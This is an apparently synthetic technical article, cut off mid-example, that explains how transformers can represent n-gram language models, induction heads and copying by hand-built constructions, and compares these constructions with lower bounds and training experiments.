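# What transformers can represent by construction: n-gram prediction, induction heads, copying and pattern matching

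## What a construction proves, and the parts it is built from

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Practically all large language models are transformers. Engineers normally train a transformer by starting with random weights, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and adjusting them over a huge amount of text until the predictions are good. Theorists also study transformers without training them, using a type of proof called a construction. They pick a function, such as "find the last place this word occurred and output the word that came after it", write down a set of weights by hand, and prove that the resulting network computes the function.

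Many constructions implement simple operations on patterns in text, such as looking up what usually follows the last two words, copying a string, or checking whether some symbols occur in a given order. These constructions are small enough that a reader can follow every number through the network. A class of transformers *represents* a function if some choice of weights computes it, and *learns* the function if training finds such weights. A construction proves only that the class represents the function.

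### The parts

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects the standard parts of these proofs as a set of recipes. The network keeps one vector, a list of *d* numbers, for each position in the text. An embedding supplies the starting vector for each token. In constructions it is usually one-hot, meaning that every vocabulary item has its own coordinate, which is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The dot product of two one-hot vectors (multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results) is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ, so a single dot product tests for a match. The network combines the embedding with a positional encoding, a vector that depends only on the position in the sequence, because the rest of the network encodes very little about order.

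Attention moves information between positions. Three matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The score of position *j*, as seen from position *i*, is the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key. Real models also divide this score by a constant, which a construction can absorb into the matrices. A weighting function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and position *i* receives the weighted average of the values. In a language model, a causal mask excludes all positions after *i*, so the network can't see the token it must predict.

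Suppose every position should fetch the token just before it. Let the positional encoding contain *j* and *j*², let the query at position *i* be (*i* − 1, 1), and let the key at position *j* be (2*j*, −*j*²). The score is then 2(*i* − 1)*j* − *j*², which peaks at *j* = *i* − 1. From position 5, the scores of positions 1 to 5 are 7, 12, 15, 16 and 15. Position 4 scores highest, so if the value is the token's one-hot vector, position 5 now holds (at least roughly) the identity of token 4. Many constructions begin with a previous-token lookup like this.

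A head is one set of query, key and value matrices. A layer runs several heads in parallel and then applies an MLP, a small feed-forward network. A transformer is a stack of these layers. Heads in the same layer all work from the same input, so a lookup that depends on the result of another lookup has to happen in a later layer. This is the main reason depth matters in what follows.

The MLP transforms the information at each position without access to the others. It consists of two linear maps with a step between them that replaces negative numbers with zero. It can compute any true-or-false function of *m* bits, although the simplest method uses 2^*m* hidden units. In a typical construction, the heads gather a few facts at one position and the MLP combines them.

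The residual connection adds the output of each attention or MLP step to its input instead of replacing the input. A construction can therefore have each layer write to coordinates of the vector that still hold zero, so every later layer can read all earlier results. Yang and colleagues compare this to a straight-line program, in which each line sets a new variable once.

Layer normalization gives the vector at each position a standard mean and size. Engineers use it to keep training stable, and many proofs leave it out. Others store every number *x* next to −*x*, so that the mean is already zero and normalization can change only the overall scale. A few use the rescaling to turn a tiny difference into a large one.

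Many models place a marker called the BOS token before the text, and a head can use it to compute a function of the current position without any positional encoding. If the head spreads its weight evenly over positions 1 to *i*, and the value is 1 at the BOS token in position 1 and 0 everywhere else, the head returns 1/*i*. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final position's vector into one score per vocabulary item, and those scores become the probabilities of the next token.

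### Hard, sparse and soft attention

In the lookup above, position 4 had the highest score, 16, and the next highest was 15. The weight it receives for that lead depends on the weighting function, which differs between theory and practice.

Hard attention puts all the weight on the top-scoring positions. If several positions tie, *unique-hard* attention picks the leftmost or the rightmost, while *average-hard* attention splits the weight equally. Either version makes the previous-token lookup exact. Average-hard attention can also compute relative frequencies. For example, if three positions tie, two holding the token *a* and one holding *b*, the output is two thirds *a* and one third *b*.

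Sparse attention is a compromise between soft and hard attention. Its usual form, sparsemax, returns the list of probabilities closest to the list of scores, many of which can be exactly zero. It splits the weight 0.75 to 0.25 between two positions whose scores are 0.5 apart. A position that outscores all others by at least 1 gets all the weight, however long the text is.

Soft attention is what standard language models use. The softmax function gives position *j* a weight proportional to the exponential of its score:

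$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives every visible position some weight. It can still closely imitate hard attention if the gap between the best score and the rest is large. If one of 1,000 positions scores *g* higher than the other 999, which all have equal scores, its weight is e^*g* / (e^*g* + 999). For this to reach 99%, e^*g* must be 99 × 999, so *g* must be ln(98,901), or about 11.5. With a million positions, *g* must be about 18.4, and a gap of 11.5 would give the top position only 9% of the weight. The required gap grows with the logarithm of the number of positions.

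Constructions usually use a general form of this calculation. If one of *n* positions scores at least γ higher than every other, the softmax weights differ from the hard ones by at most 2*n*e^−γ in total. When the values are all 0 or 1 and the length never exceeds *N*, the *Cookbook* scales the gap up to ln(8*N*), about 9 for *N* = 1,000, which keeps the error to at most 1/4. A true 0 then comes out as at most 1/4 and a true 1 as at least 3/4, so an MLP can round both to exact values before the next layer uses them.

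The logarithm is not needed where scores drop quickly on both sides of the highest-scoring position. In the previous-token lookup, a position at distance *r* from the target scores *r*² lower, so multiplying all scores by about 5.3 gives the target 99% of the weight at any length. But this requires a positional encoding that contains *j*², which grows without limit.

*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a 2020 result by Michael Hahn. Suppose a transformer has soft attention, the same weights at every input length *n*, positional encodings of bounded size, and operations at each position whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in their input. Then changing one earlier token changes the final output by at most a constant times 1/*n*. If the correct answer depends on a single token, such a transformer cannot keep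 a fixed margin between its "yes" and "no" outputs as inputs get longer. A construction that does keep this margin must drop at least one of the assumptions.

Each known workaround drops one of the assumptions. A proof can let positional encodings grow, round intermediate results using a network whose size depends on the length, or use layer normalization without the small constant that normally stops it from dividing by nearly zero. It can also divide all scores by a temperature that shrinks as the text gets longer. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) also uses a temperature to write both kinds of attention as one formula, which approaches average-hard attention as the temperature goes to zero. Yang and colleagues cite two sets of experiments in which a temperature proportional to 1/log *n*, the rate we would expect from the 11.5 calculation, could improve length generalization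 (performance on inputs longer than any seen in training).

### A table in the weights or a count from the prompt

"N-gram prediction" can refer to two quite different functions. One is the *n-gram language model*, which *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) defines as a model in which the probability of the next token depends only on the *n* − 1 tokens before it. Such a model amounts to a fixed table with one row for each possible history. Here *order* means the number of preceding tokens that matter, so an n-gram model has order *n* − 1. A transformer that represents an n-gram model holds the table in its weights, and the table is the same for every text.

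*In-context counting* of order *k* uses no stored table. It predicts the next token from how often each token followed the last *k* tokens earlier in the same prompt. For order 1, *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) scores each token *i* by the number of places where *i* came directly after a copy of the current token. With *p* as the current position, that count is

$$c(i) = \#\{\, j < p : x_j = x_p \text{ and } x_{j+1} = i \,\}$$

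and dividing it by the total over all tokens gives a probability.

Given the string *qaqaqbq*, with one letter per token, a fixed table of English letter pairs predicts *u* next, because *u* is by far the most common letter after *q* in English. In-context counting of order 1 uses only the string itself, where *a* has followed *q* twice and *b* once, so it gives *a* a probability of 2/3, *b* 1/3 and *u* 0.

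One network can do both. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained a simplified two-layer model on sequences that mixed global letter-pair statistics with statistics particular to each sequence. The model learned the global statistics quickly and the in-context mechanism more slowly. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) constructs a model by hand that combines stored knowledge in a feed-forward layer with evidence from the prompt, supplied by an induction head. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed. Both sources contribute to the final scores, so the prediction depends on their relative strength. If the stored table gives a token zero probability, its logarithm is minus infinity, and no amount of evidence in the prompt can make the model predict that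 token.

### What the proofs settle

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, while a *lower bound* proves that none exist for any transformer below some size or depth. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) traces most lower bounds for one-layer transformers to communication complexity, and many of those for deeper ones to reductions from other models of computation. In the one-layer argument, two people each hold part of the input, and we count the bits they must exchange to compute the function. Each head in a single layer outputs only a weighted average, which the two can compute by exchanging a short message, so a small layer can't compute a function that requires a long one.

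A construction and a lower bound can together show how much depth a task needs. Two layers are enough to copy what followed the last occurrence of a token, whereas a single layer needs a size that grows at least in proportion to the input length. Neither result shows what a model will learn in training. A construction can be correct even if training fails, and a model that trains successfully may use a different mechanism.

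For any construction, we should ask exactly which function it computes, whether the answer is exact or approximate, and whether one set of weights works at every length or each maximum length *N* needs a new network. The exact function matters because people loosely describe the table, the count and a rule that copies whatever followed the most recent matching token all as predicting from pairs, though their predictions can differ. On *qaqaqbq*, the copying rule predicts *b*, unlike the table or the count.

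Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, list the main resources a construction uses: the number of layers *L* (the depth), the number of heads *H*, the embedding dimension *d*, and the precision *p*, which is the number of bits for each number inside the network. They use "width" for the product *Hdp*, roughly the number of bits that one layer's heads can deliver to a position. More commonly, width means *d* alone, which is the safer reading unless a theorem defines it otherwise.

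Precision is the easiest of these to overlook. Papers commonly assume that *p* grows like log *n*, the growth needed to give each position its own number (10 bits for 1,000 positions, 20 for a million). With a constant number of bits, even plain averaging fails on long inputs. In a fixed-point format with 8 binary places, for example, the smallest positive number is 1/256, so the weight of 1/1,000 needed to average 1,000 positions rounds to zero.

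The precision, depth and width that a construction requires can be a poor guide to what trained models need on the same task. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, note that practical models run at 16 or even 8 bits, often with little loss, while rounding can break some log-precision constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits. Their own constructions keep precision very low and instead let depth and width grow with the logarithm of the sequence length. They then trained small transformers to imitate a search algorithm on Sudoku puzzles, writing out every step. Six-layer models did badly on long solutions. Using eight layers fixed the problem, while moving from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference. This result covers one task and one family of models, but it suggests that theorems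 with assumptions closer to real networks are a better guide to how those networks behave. Brösamle and Eckstein also warn that being able to represent a task, even under realistic assumptions, does not generally mean a transformer can learn it, since transformers remain hard to train on some tasks that their constructions cover.

Researchers can also look inside a trained model for the constructed mechanism. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) plots the attention weights of a trained transformer with eight layers and one head per layer. When the input ends in *nh*, the head in layer 5 appears to put its weight on tokens that came directly after earlier copies of *nh*, much as a hand-built order-2 lookup would. This is good evidence that something like the construction can arise in training, but an attention plot can't show how much of the model's prediction depends on that head. In their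 proofs, Svete and Cotterell also build the same n-gram model in two ways, with several heads in one layer and with one head in each of several layers, so a researcher who looks for only one layout could easily miss the other.

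## Storing a fixed n-gram table in the weights

An n-gram language model looks up the last *n* − 1 tokens in a table and outputs the next-token probabilities stored there. Svete and Cotterell prove that for every n-gram model, there is a hard-attention transformer that gives the same probability to every string, however long. Their three constructions use *n* − 1 heads in one layer, one head in each of *n* − 1 layers, and a single head in a single layer followed by a more elaborate decoder.

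As an example, take a 4-gram model whose vocabulary is *the*, *cat*, *sat*, *on* and *mat*, plus the BOS marker. The text so far is *the cat sat on the*, and the network must predict token 6 from position 5. It needs the row for *sat on the*. (The proof puts three BOS tokens before the text, so that even the first word has a full history.)

### One head per token

In the first construction, three heads in one layer fetch the tokens at positions 5, 4 and 3, which are 0, 1 and 2 steps back. Each head encodes position *t* as the pair (√(1/*t*), √(1 − 1/*t*)), a vector of length 1. For a head that goes *h* steps back, the query at position *i* is the pair for *i*, and the key at position *j* is the pair for *j* + *h*. The score is the dot product of the query and key, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when they are identical, at *j* = *i* − *h*. For the head that goes two steps back, positions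 1 to 5 score 0.988, 0.998, 1, 0.999 and 0.997. Hard attention gives position 3 all the weight, and the head returns the one-hot vector for *sat*.

The winning margin here is less than 0.001, and it shrinks with the cube of the position. At position 1,000 it is about one part in eight billion, too small to detect in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The square roots also generally have no finite binary expansion. Svete and Cotterell chose this encoding because it stays bounded and works with an ordinary dot product. They point out that a network can instead store the plain number *t*, which needs only a logarithmic number of bits, but the encoding then grows with the text and the scoring function is less standard.

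The MLP then turns the three tokens into a single index. Its input has a separate slot for each head, and each slot contains a single 1. There are 6³ = 216 possible histories, and the MLP has one hidden unit for each. The unit for *sat on the* adds up the three matching coordinates, subtracts 2 and replaces a negative result with 0. It therefore outputs 1 if all three tokens match and 0 otherwise. Because every head has its own slot, *on sat the* activates a different unit. The hidden layer's output is a one-hot vector with 216 coordinates.

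The output matrix holds the table, with one column for each history and the logarithm of a probability in each entry. For example, suppose the table gives *mat* probability 0.6, *cat* 0.3 and the end of the text 0.1 after *sat on the*. Multiplying the matrix by the one-hot vector for this history selects its column, so the scores are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Softmax exponentiates them, which gives back the original probabilities. These already add up to 1, so normalizing doesn't change them. The other tokens have probability 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. The proof allows this value, but a network with finite weights could only give those tokens probabilities very close to 0.

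### One layer per token

The second construction has a single head in each layer, and that head always attends to the position just before. Each layer copies one token from there into the next free slot:

| | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *sat* | *on* | *the* |
| After layer 1 | *sat, cat* | *on, sat* | *the, on* |
| After layer 2 | *sat, cat, the* | *on, sat, cat* | *the, on, sat* |

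The token *sat* reaches position 5 in two steps, through position 4, although no head attends two positions back. The MLP and the output matrix then work as before.

The theorems allow *n* − 1 heads or layers, but *n* − 2 are enough, because the residual connection already carries the current token. A 4-gram model needs to fetch only two earlier tokens, and a bigram model (*n* = 2) needs no attention at all.

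### One head and one layer

With a single head in a single layer, the network must attend to all three tokens at once. The scoring function gives 0 to the last three positions and a negative score to all earlier ones, so average-hard attention puts a third of the weight on each of the three. A plain average would lose the tokens' order, so Svete and Cotterell multiply the one-hot vector of the token at position *j* by 10^−*j*, which encodes its position as a decimal place.

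After rescaling, the coordinate for *sat* is 0.100, for *on* 0.010 and for *the* 0.001. If a token repeats, its coordinate has a 1 for each occurrence, so the history *the cat the* gives 0.101 for *the* and 0.010 for *cat*. An MLP with *n* − 1 layers then reads one digit per layer. Each layer multiplies the coordinates by 10, checks whether each result is at least 1 and subtracts the digit. The digits identify the token at each position, so the network can build the same one-hot index as before.

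This version differs most from real transformers. Its token embeddings combine token and position in a way that a simple sum of the two can't, its scoring function is not a plain dot product, and its rescaling step divides the vector by the sum of its entries, which a standard MLP doesn't do. It also uses one decimal digit per position, so the number of bits it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. At position 1,000 the scale factor is 10^−1000, but ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers only go down to about 10^−308.

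### The size of the table

The versions with several heads or several layers need few resources in most respects. The vector at each position needs O(*n*|Σ|) coordinates, where |Σ| is the vocabulary size, to hold a few one-hot tokens and some position numbers. With the plain encoding *t*, each number needs O(log *N*) bits for a text of length *N*. Neither the depth nor the number of heads grows with the length of the text. Svete and Cotterell compare this with an earlier general construction for finite automata, which would need (|Σ|^(*n*−1))² (*n* − 1) log |Σ| layers for the same task. For the toy model above, that is more than 100,000 layers instead of three.

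The construction is large because its final vector has |Σ|^(*n*−1) coordinates. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. With that vocabulary, a 4-gram model would need a final vector with 50,257³ coordinates, or about 127 trillion, and an output matrix with about 6.4 × 10^18 entries. Even a trigram model would need a final vector with 2.5 billion coordinates, compared with 1,600 in the largest version of GPT-2.

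In principle, the final vector needs no more coordinates than there are tokens to score. For instance, we could move the table into the MLP and let the final vector hold the log-probabilities directly, but the MLP would then need 127 trillion hidden units. Svete and Cotterell mention factoring the table into smaller matrices, which works only if the table has enough structure and may require more bits per number.

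*Next-token prediction capacity* (Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows, by counting free numbers, that no cleverer design can store an arbitrary table in fewer parameters. A distribution over ω tokens has ω − 1 free numbers, since the probabilities must add up to 1, so arbitrary distributions for *m* contexts have *m*(ω − 1). A network whose output varies smoothly with its *k* parameters cannot reach every point of a space with more than *k* dimensions, so *m* can be at most *k*/(ω − 1). By this bound, a network that can store any 4-gram table over GPT-2's vocabulary needs at least about 6.4 × 10^18 parameters, the same as the output matrix above.

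Madden and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention comes within a constant factor of this limit. Its attention maps each whole context to a unique number, and the MLP fits the required outputs to those numbers. This construction memorizes a finite list of contexts, so it would treat *the cat sat on the* and *mat cat sat on the* as unrelated, whereas a 4-gram lookup uses the same entry for both.

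### Sparse and soft attention

Hard attention is awkward to train because a small change in the scores usually leaves the attention weights unchanged. Svete and Cotterell therefore prove the one-layer, *n* − 1 head result again for sparse attention, which does respond to small changes. Each position stores its number *t*, and its score is minus its distance from the target. The target's score is then at least 1 higher than any other at every text length, which is enough for sparsemax to give it all the weight. This requires an encoding that grows without limit. With a bounded encoding, distant positions become harder to tell apart as the text grows, and sparsemax cannot widen the gaps between them.

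Svete and Cotterell did not use softmax attention because multiplying the scores by a large constant does not generally keep its error small over arbitrarily long strings. They conjecture that softmax attention can approximate language models whose average string length is finite.

For this function, though, it looks possible to do better with the parts from the previous section. If attention scores fall with the square of the distance from the target, a fixed multiplier keeps 99% of the weight on the target at any length. The three coordinates for the correct history then sum to at least 2.97, and those for any other history to at most 2.01. An MLP can map sums above 2.75 to exactly 1 and sums below 2.25 to exactly 0, which makes the rest of the lookup exact. This again requires an unbounded positional encoding and enough precision to store it.

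Softmax transformers need some information about position. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, prove that softmax transformers with fixed precision and no positional encodings recognize exactly the languages of *partially ordered* automata, machines that read one token at a time and never return to a state they have left. An automaton that tracks the second-to-last token must return to the same states repeatedly on an input such as *abababab*, so these transformers cannot represent every trigram model at all lengths.

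Hard attention can work without positional encodings if ties go to the rightmost position. When each position sees only earlier ones and all scores are equal, the head always picks the previous token, which is all that the one-layer-per-token construction requires. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) proves that such transformers compute exactly the distributions of *counter-free* deterministic automata. In a counter-free automaton, repeating any string often enough stops changing the state. Every n-gram model meets this condition, because after enough repeats the last *n* − 1 tokens stay the same. So does a model whose predictions depend on whether some token has occurred anywhere so far, which no n-gram model can represent. Svete and Cotterell expected that transformers could represent much more than n-gram models, and this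 result identifies exactly what they can represent with this kind of hard attention.

### Why single heads don't settle the question

The three constructions output the same probabilities but have quite different attention patterns. In the first, each head attends to the token at its own fixed distance. In the second, every head attends to the previous token. In the third, one head spreads its weight evenly over the last three tokens, which appears to discard their order. Svete and Cotterell infer that there is no canonical way to tell whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model by looking at individual components, such as the positions its heads attend to.

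I think this inference is right if you have only the attention patterns of single heads, but there is less ambiguity in practice than the three theorems suggest. The decimal encoding relies on parts that standard models don't have, so the realistic alternatives are several heads, several layers or a mixture of the two. Svete and Cotterell point out that trained models normally use dense vectors, whereas the constructions use one-hot vectors.

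Researchers can also test whether a model is an n-gram model without knowing its mechanism. An n-gram model's predictions must stay the same if we keep the last *n* − 1 tokens fixed and change everything before them. If the predictions change, the model is not an n-gram model for that *n*, though a finite number of such tests can't prove that it is one.

### Can training find the table?

Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, tested whether training finds such weights. They generated random n-gram models, sampled 50,000 training strings from each, and trained small transformers with GPT-2's architecture and between 500,000 and 4 million parameters. They then used 30,000 new strings to estimate the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of a string's true probability to the probability the trained model gives it. Lower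 is better, and zero is a perfect match.

The random models came in two main kinds. In an *arbitrary table*, each history has its own independent random distribution. In a *shared-parameter* model, every token has a random vector of 16 numbers, and a single matrix turns the vectors of the tokens in a history into scores for the next token. What a network learns about a token in one history therefore also applies to that token in other histories.

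Svete and colleagues compared transformers with three alternatives. Classic counting records how often each token followed each history, usually with smoothing, which moves some probability to continuations that are rare or absent in the training data. A log-linear model learns one matrix on top of one-hot histories. A neural n-gram model is a small MLP that learns a vector for each token but reads only a fixed number of recent tokens. The scores below are for the best version of each method:

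| Random model | Counting | Log-linear | Neural n-gram | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, *n* = 4, 16 symbols | 1.9 | 112 | 40 | 11 |
| Arbitrary, *n* = 6, 8 symbols | 3.0 | 101 | 61 | 67 |
| Arbitrary, *n* = 6, 16 symbols | 50 | 118 | 90 | 86 |
| Shared, *n* = 4, 64 symbols | 2.1 | 32 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Shared, *n* = 6, 16 symbols | 3.1 | 28 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Shared, *n* = 12, 256 symbols | 90 | 62 | 11 | 34 |

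The transformers did badly on the arbitrary table with *n* = 6 and 16 symbols, but that result is weak evidence about learning. The table has 16⁵ (about a million) histories, each with about 15 free numbers. The bound of Madden and colleagues implies that 4 million parameters are too few to match every such table. The training data were also sparse, with about two examples per history if the strings averaged 40 tokens as intended.

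The case with 8 symbols is much clearer because it has only 32,768 histories and about 230,000 free numbers, fewer than the parameters of even the smallest transformer, and about 60 training examples per history. Counting came within 3.0 of the true model, while the best transformer scored 67. Suitable weights should exist, but training did not find them. Svete and colleagues used a single learning rate and only ten passes over the data, so longer or better-tuned training might have worked better. Madden and colleagues trained transformers of near-minimal size to the lowest possible loss, but they measured the loss on the training text, where memorizing is enough.

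For large models with shared parameters, the ranking reverses. With *n* = 12 and 256 symbols, almost every 11-token history in a test string is new, so counting has few relevant examples to use and scores 90. The transformer can use what it learned about each token elsewhere, and scores 34. The neural n-gram model does far better, at 11. Its score hardly changed when Svete and colleagues let it read 19 tokens instead of 11, so being given the correct *n* doesn't explain its advantage. On small models with shared parameters, counting still slightly beats the transformer.

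Parameter sharing does not explain the whole difference. Svete and colleagues describe counting as doing equally well on both kinds of model, but with *n* = 6 and 16 symbols its score improves from 50 to 3.1 when the parameters are shared. Counting cannot exploit the sharing, so the random models with shared parameters must also be easier in some other way. The kind of sharing also matters. In a variant where each token has its own independent parameters instead of a short vector, the transformer scored 118 at *n* = 12 and 256 symbols, not far ahead of counting at 142.

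Extra layers and heads both helped, as the constructions would suggest. In a regression across the experiments, layers had about twice the effect of heads, although the two are interchangeable in the theorems. On the largest shared-parameter models, transformers with one layer and one head scored 82, even though one of each is enough in theory. Sparse attention had a smaller effect overall but mattered more for long histories. It improved the best score from 2.6 to 2.4 at *n* = 4 with 64 symbols, and from 48 to 34 at *n* = 12 with 256 symbols.

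### Adding the table as a separate part

Some engineers now give the model a separate n-gram memory, so that the rest of the network doesn't have to store these patterns. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces a module called Engram, which looks up the last few tokens in a large table of learned vectors. A table with a row for every possible sequence would be too large to store, so Engram uses hash functions, which are fixed rules that turn any sequence of tokens into a row number. The table can then be any size, but unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. Engram reduces the effect of these collisions by using several hash functions for each sequence length and by merging tokens that mean nearly the same thing.

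The table in the proofs determines the prediction by itself, but Engram only supplies a vector to a middle layer, and a gate reduces that vector's influence when it disagrees with the wider context. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes the gate as opening for multi-token names and fixed phrases, and places Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15 of the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. According to *NGM* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also combines hashed n-gram vectors with a gate. *NGM* proposes a version that needs no additional training because it builds the n-gram vectors from the model's existing token embeddings.

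## Finding the last occurrence of a token and copying what followed

Instead of using a stored table, a network can predict from the text itself. The simplest way is to find the last earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define this function at every position of a string. If *x*_*i* is the token at position *i*, the output is

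$$\tau_i = x_{j+1}, \qquad j = \max\{\, m < i : x_m = x_i \,\}$$

and if there is no such *j*, the output is a blank. For the string *cabda*, with one letter per token, the first four outputs are blank because each letter is new. The fifth is *b*, because the earlier *a* is at position 2 and *b* comes right after it.

### Induction heads in small trained models

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "induction head" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They trained transformers with one or two layers and no MLPs, then multiplied the weight matrices together to work out how each head affects the prediction.

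In a one-layer model, a head's attention to an earlier token depends on that token and the current one, but what the head adds to the prediction depends only on the earlier token. If a head makes *mind* more likely after *keep … in* and *bay* more likely after *keep … at*, it must also make *bay* more likely after *keep … in*. Most of the heads in these models copied earlier tokens (10 of 12 in one model, by a rough measure). These heads could choose what to copy only by how plausible it was after the current token in general, not by what had followed that token earlier in the text.

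The two-layer models did better. In the one Elhage and colleagues analysed in detail, a first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and some second-layer heads used its output to compute their keys. Those second-layer heads attended to tokens that came right after earlier copies of the current token, and made those tokens more likely to be predicted next. If there was no earlier copy, they attended to the start token and did nothing. They also worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which words go together are useless. This is good evidence that the heads compare tokens and don't just rely on familiar pairs.

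### Building the circuit with two heads

A construction needs one head in each of two layers. This is how it works on *cabda*, with a BOS token at position 0:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | BOS | *c* | *a* | *b* | *d* | *a* |
| Previous token, stored by layer 1 | none | BOS | *c* | *a* | *b* | *d* |
| Layer 2 score, seen from position 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

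In layer 1, every position attends to the previous token and stores it in spare coordinates. In layer 2, the query is the one-hot vector of the current token, the key is the one-hot vector of the stored previous token, and the value is the position's own token. From position 5, where the current token is *a*, only position 3 has a matching key, so the head returns *b*. The earlier *a* gets no attention because the token before it is *c*.

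When no earlier token matches, the head attends to the BOS token, whose value is the blank symbol. The BOS key is 1/2 in every token coordinate, so it scores 1/2 against any query, which is more than a non-match but less than a match. The heads that Elhage and colleagues found also attend to the start token when there is no match.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the circuit in trained models into steps and traces the inputs of the second-layer head. As in the construction, the query comes from the current token's own vector and the key comes from the previous-token head, but the value can also come through other first-layer heads.

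The two lookups can also happen in the opposite order. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 has a second mechanism, called pointer arithmetic. On *cabda*, a head at position 5 would first find the earlier *a* and copy its position number, 2. A head in a later layer would then attend to position 2 + 1 and copy *b*. This needs position information that later layers can read, which some positional encodings don't provide. Like the first construction, this one takes two layers, and its second head attends to the same position.

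### When the token has occurred more than once

If the current token appears several times earlier in the sequence, several positions tie with a score of 1. The function the network computes then depends on how it handles ties. On *qaqaqbq*, taking the latest match predicts *b*, while taking the most frequent continuation predicts *a*. Averaging over all matches gives some weight to both.

To select the latest match, Yang and colleagues add a small term to each score that rises with the position *j*, such as a multiple of −1/*j*. The term must be small enough that a late non-match never scores higher than an early match. The differences between neighbouring positions are then tiny (at most one part in a million around position 1,000), so selecting the latest match is easy with hard attention but difficult with softmax.

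Softmax works better with larger scores. Suppose no text is longer than *N* tokens, and let a match at position *j* score *N* + *j*, a non-match score *j*, and the BOS token score *N* + 1. No match can occur before position 2, so every match beats the BOS token, which beats every non-match. The scores are all different whole numbers, so if we multiply them by 5, softmax gives the highest at least 99% of the attention, however many positions there are. The drawback is that the network's weights now depend on *N*, and the network needs about log *N* bits to store a position.

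When there is no match, Yang and colleagues' version predicts the current token instead of a blank. Without a BOS token, all scores are 0 in this case, so a head with rightmost tie-breaking picks the current position.

Averaging over the matches requires no tie-breaking. With average-hard attention, the result is exactly in-context counting of order 1. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one softmax head each and no MLPs are enough for a version of this. It also criticizes earlier work for considering only the most recent match. The size of the second layer's weights controls how strongly attention concentrates on the matches.

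To find the most frequent continuation, Yang and colleagues keep a running count of every possible pair of tokens and use an MLP to compare the counts. This requires 16 counts for a four-letter alphabet and 2.5 billion for GPT-2's vocabulary. Averaging over the matches takes far fewer resources. The average already contains the relative frequencies, so the network only has to pick the largest.

When a token always has the same continuation within a text, all these rules give the same prediction, and a head can attend to any match. Much of the experimental work uses data of this kind.

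### Storing both tokens in the same coordinates

The version above keeps the current token and the previous token in separate coordinates. Bietti and colleagues add them together in the same coordinates, which is closer to how trained models work. Each token and each position gets a random *d*-dimensional vector of length about 1. The dot product of two of these vectors is typically around 1/√*d*, or 0.09 for *d* = 128, so they are nearly orthogonal.

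The first layer multiplies the copied vector of the previous token by a fixed random matrix before adding it to the current token's vector. Without this step, the network couldn't tell which token was which. The multiplication produces a new vector nearly orthogonal to the original, so *a* now has two vectors, one representing "the current token is *a*" and the other "the previous token was *a*".

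The second layer needs a key matrix that matches the two. If *u*_*k* is the ordinary vector for token *k* and *r*_*k* is the remapped one, that matrix is

$$W = \sum_k u_k r_k^\top$$

Multiplying *W* by *r*_*a* gives approximately *u*_*a*, because *r*_*a* has a dot product of about 1 with itself and close to 0 with every other *r*_*k*. So the score is close to 1 if the current token matches the stored previous token, and close to 0 otherwise. Bietti and colleagues build the other two main matrices in the same way. One matches each position to the position before it, and the other turns the vector of the copied token into a prediction of that token. Scaling up the key matrices makes the attention sharper.

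They also tested whether ordinary training finds a circuit like this. They generated sequences of 256 characters using letter-pair statistics from Shakespeare, but gave each sequence a few "trigger" characters, each always followed by one character chosen at random for that sequence. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned to predict the character after a trigger from the trigger's second occurrence onward, with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached only about 55%.

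The attention patterns of the two-layer models matched the construction. But with fixed triggers, the second head was active only for those characters, so the model had learned a narrower function than the one in the proof. With varying triggers, the head was active for every repeated character.

### Why a small single layer is not enough

In a single layer, no position holds both the token to match and the token that follows it. In *cabda*, the head can find the earlier *a* at position 2, but that position has no information about what comes next. Position 3 holds the answer, *b*, but no record that *a* came before it. Sanford and colleagues turn this intuition into a lower bound by using the transformer as a way for two people to communicate.

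Alice has a string of *k* bits, and Bob has a number *i* between 1 and *k*. Alice can send Bob one message, after which Bob must name her *i*-th bit. She doesn't know *i*, so she has to send at least *k* bits. If she sent fewer, there would be fewer possible messages than strings, so two strings would produce the same message. Those strings differ in at least one bit, and if *i* is the position of that bit, Bob would be wrong about one of them.

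Alice and Bob now combine their inputs into a single string. Before each of Alice's bits, Bob puts a question mark if it is the bit he wants and a 0 if it isn't. The string ends with another question mark. If Alice has 101 and Bob wants bit 2, the string is

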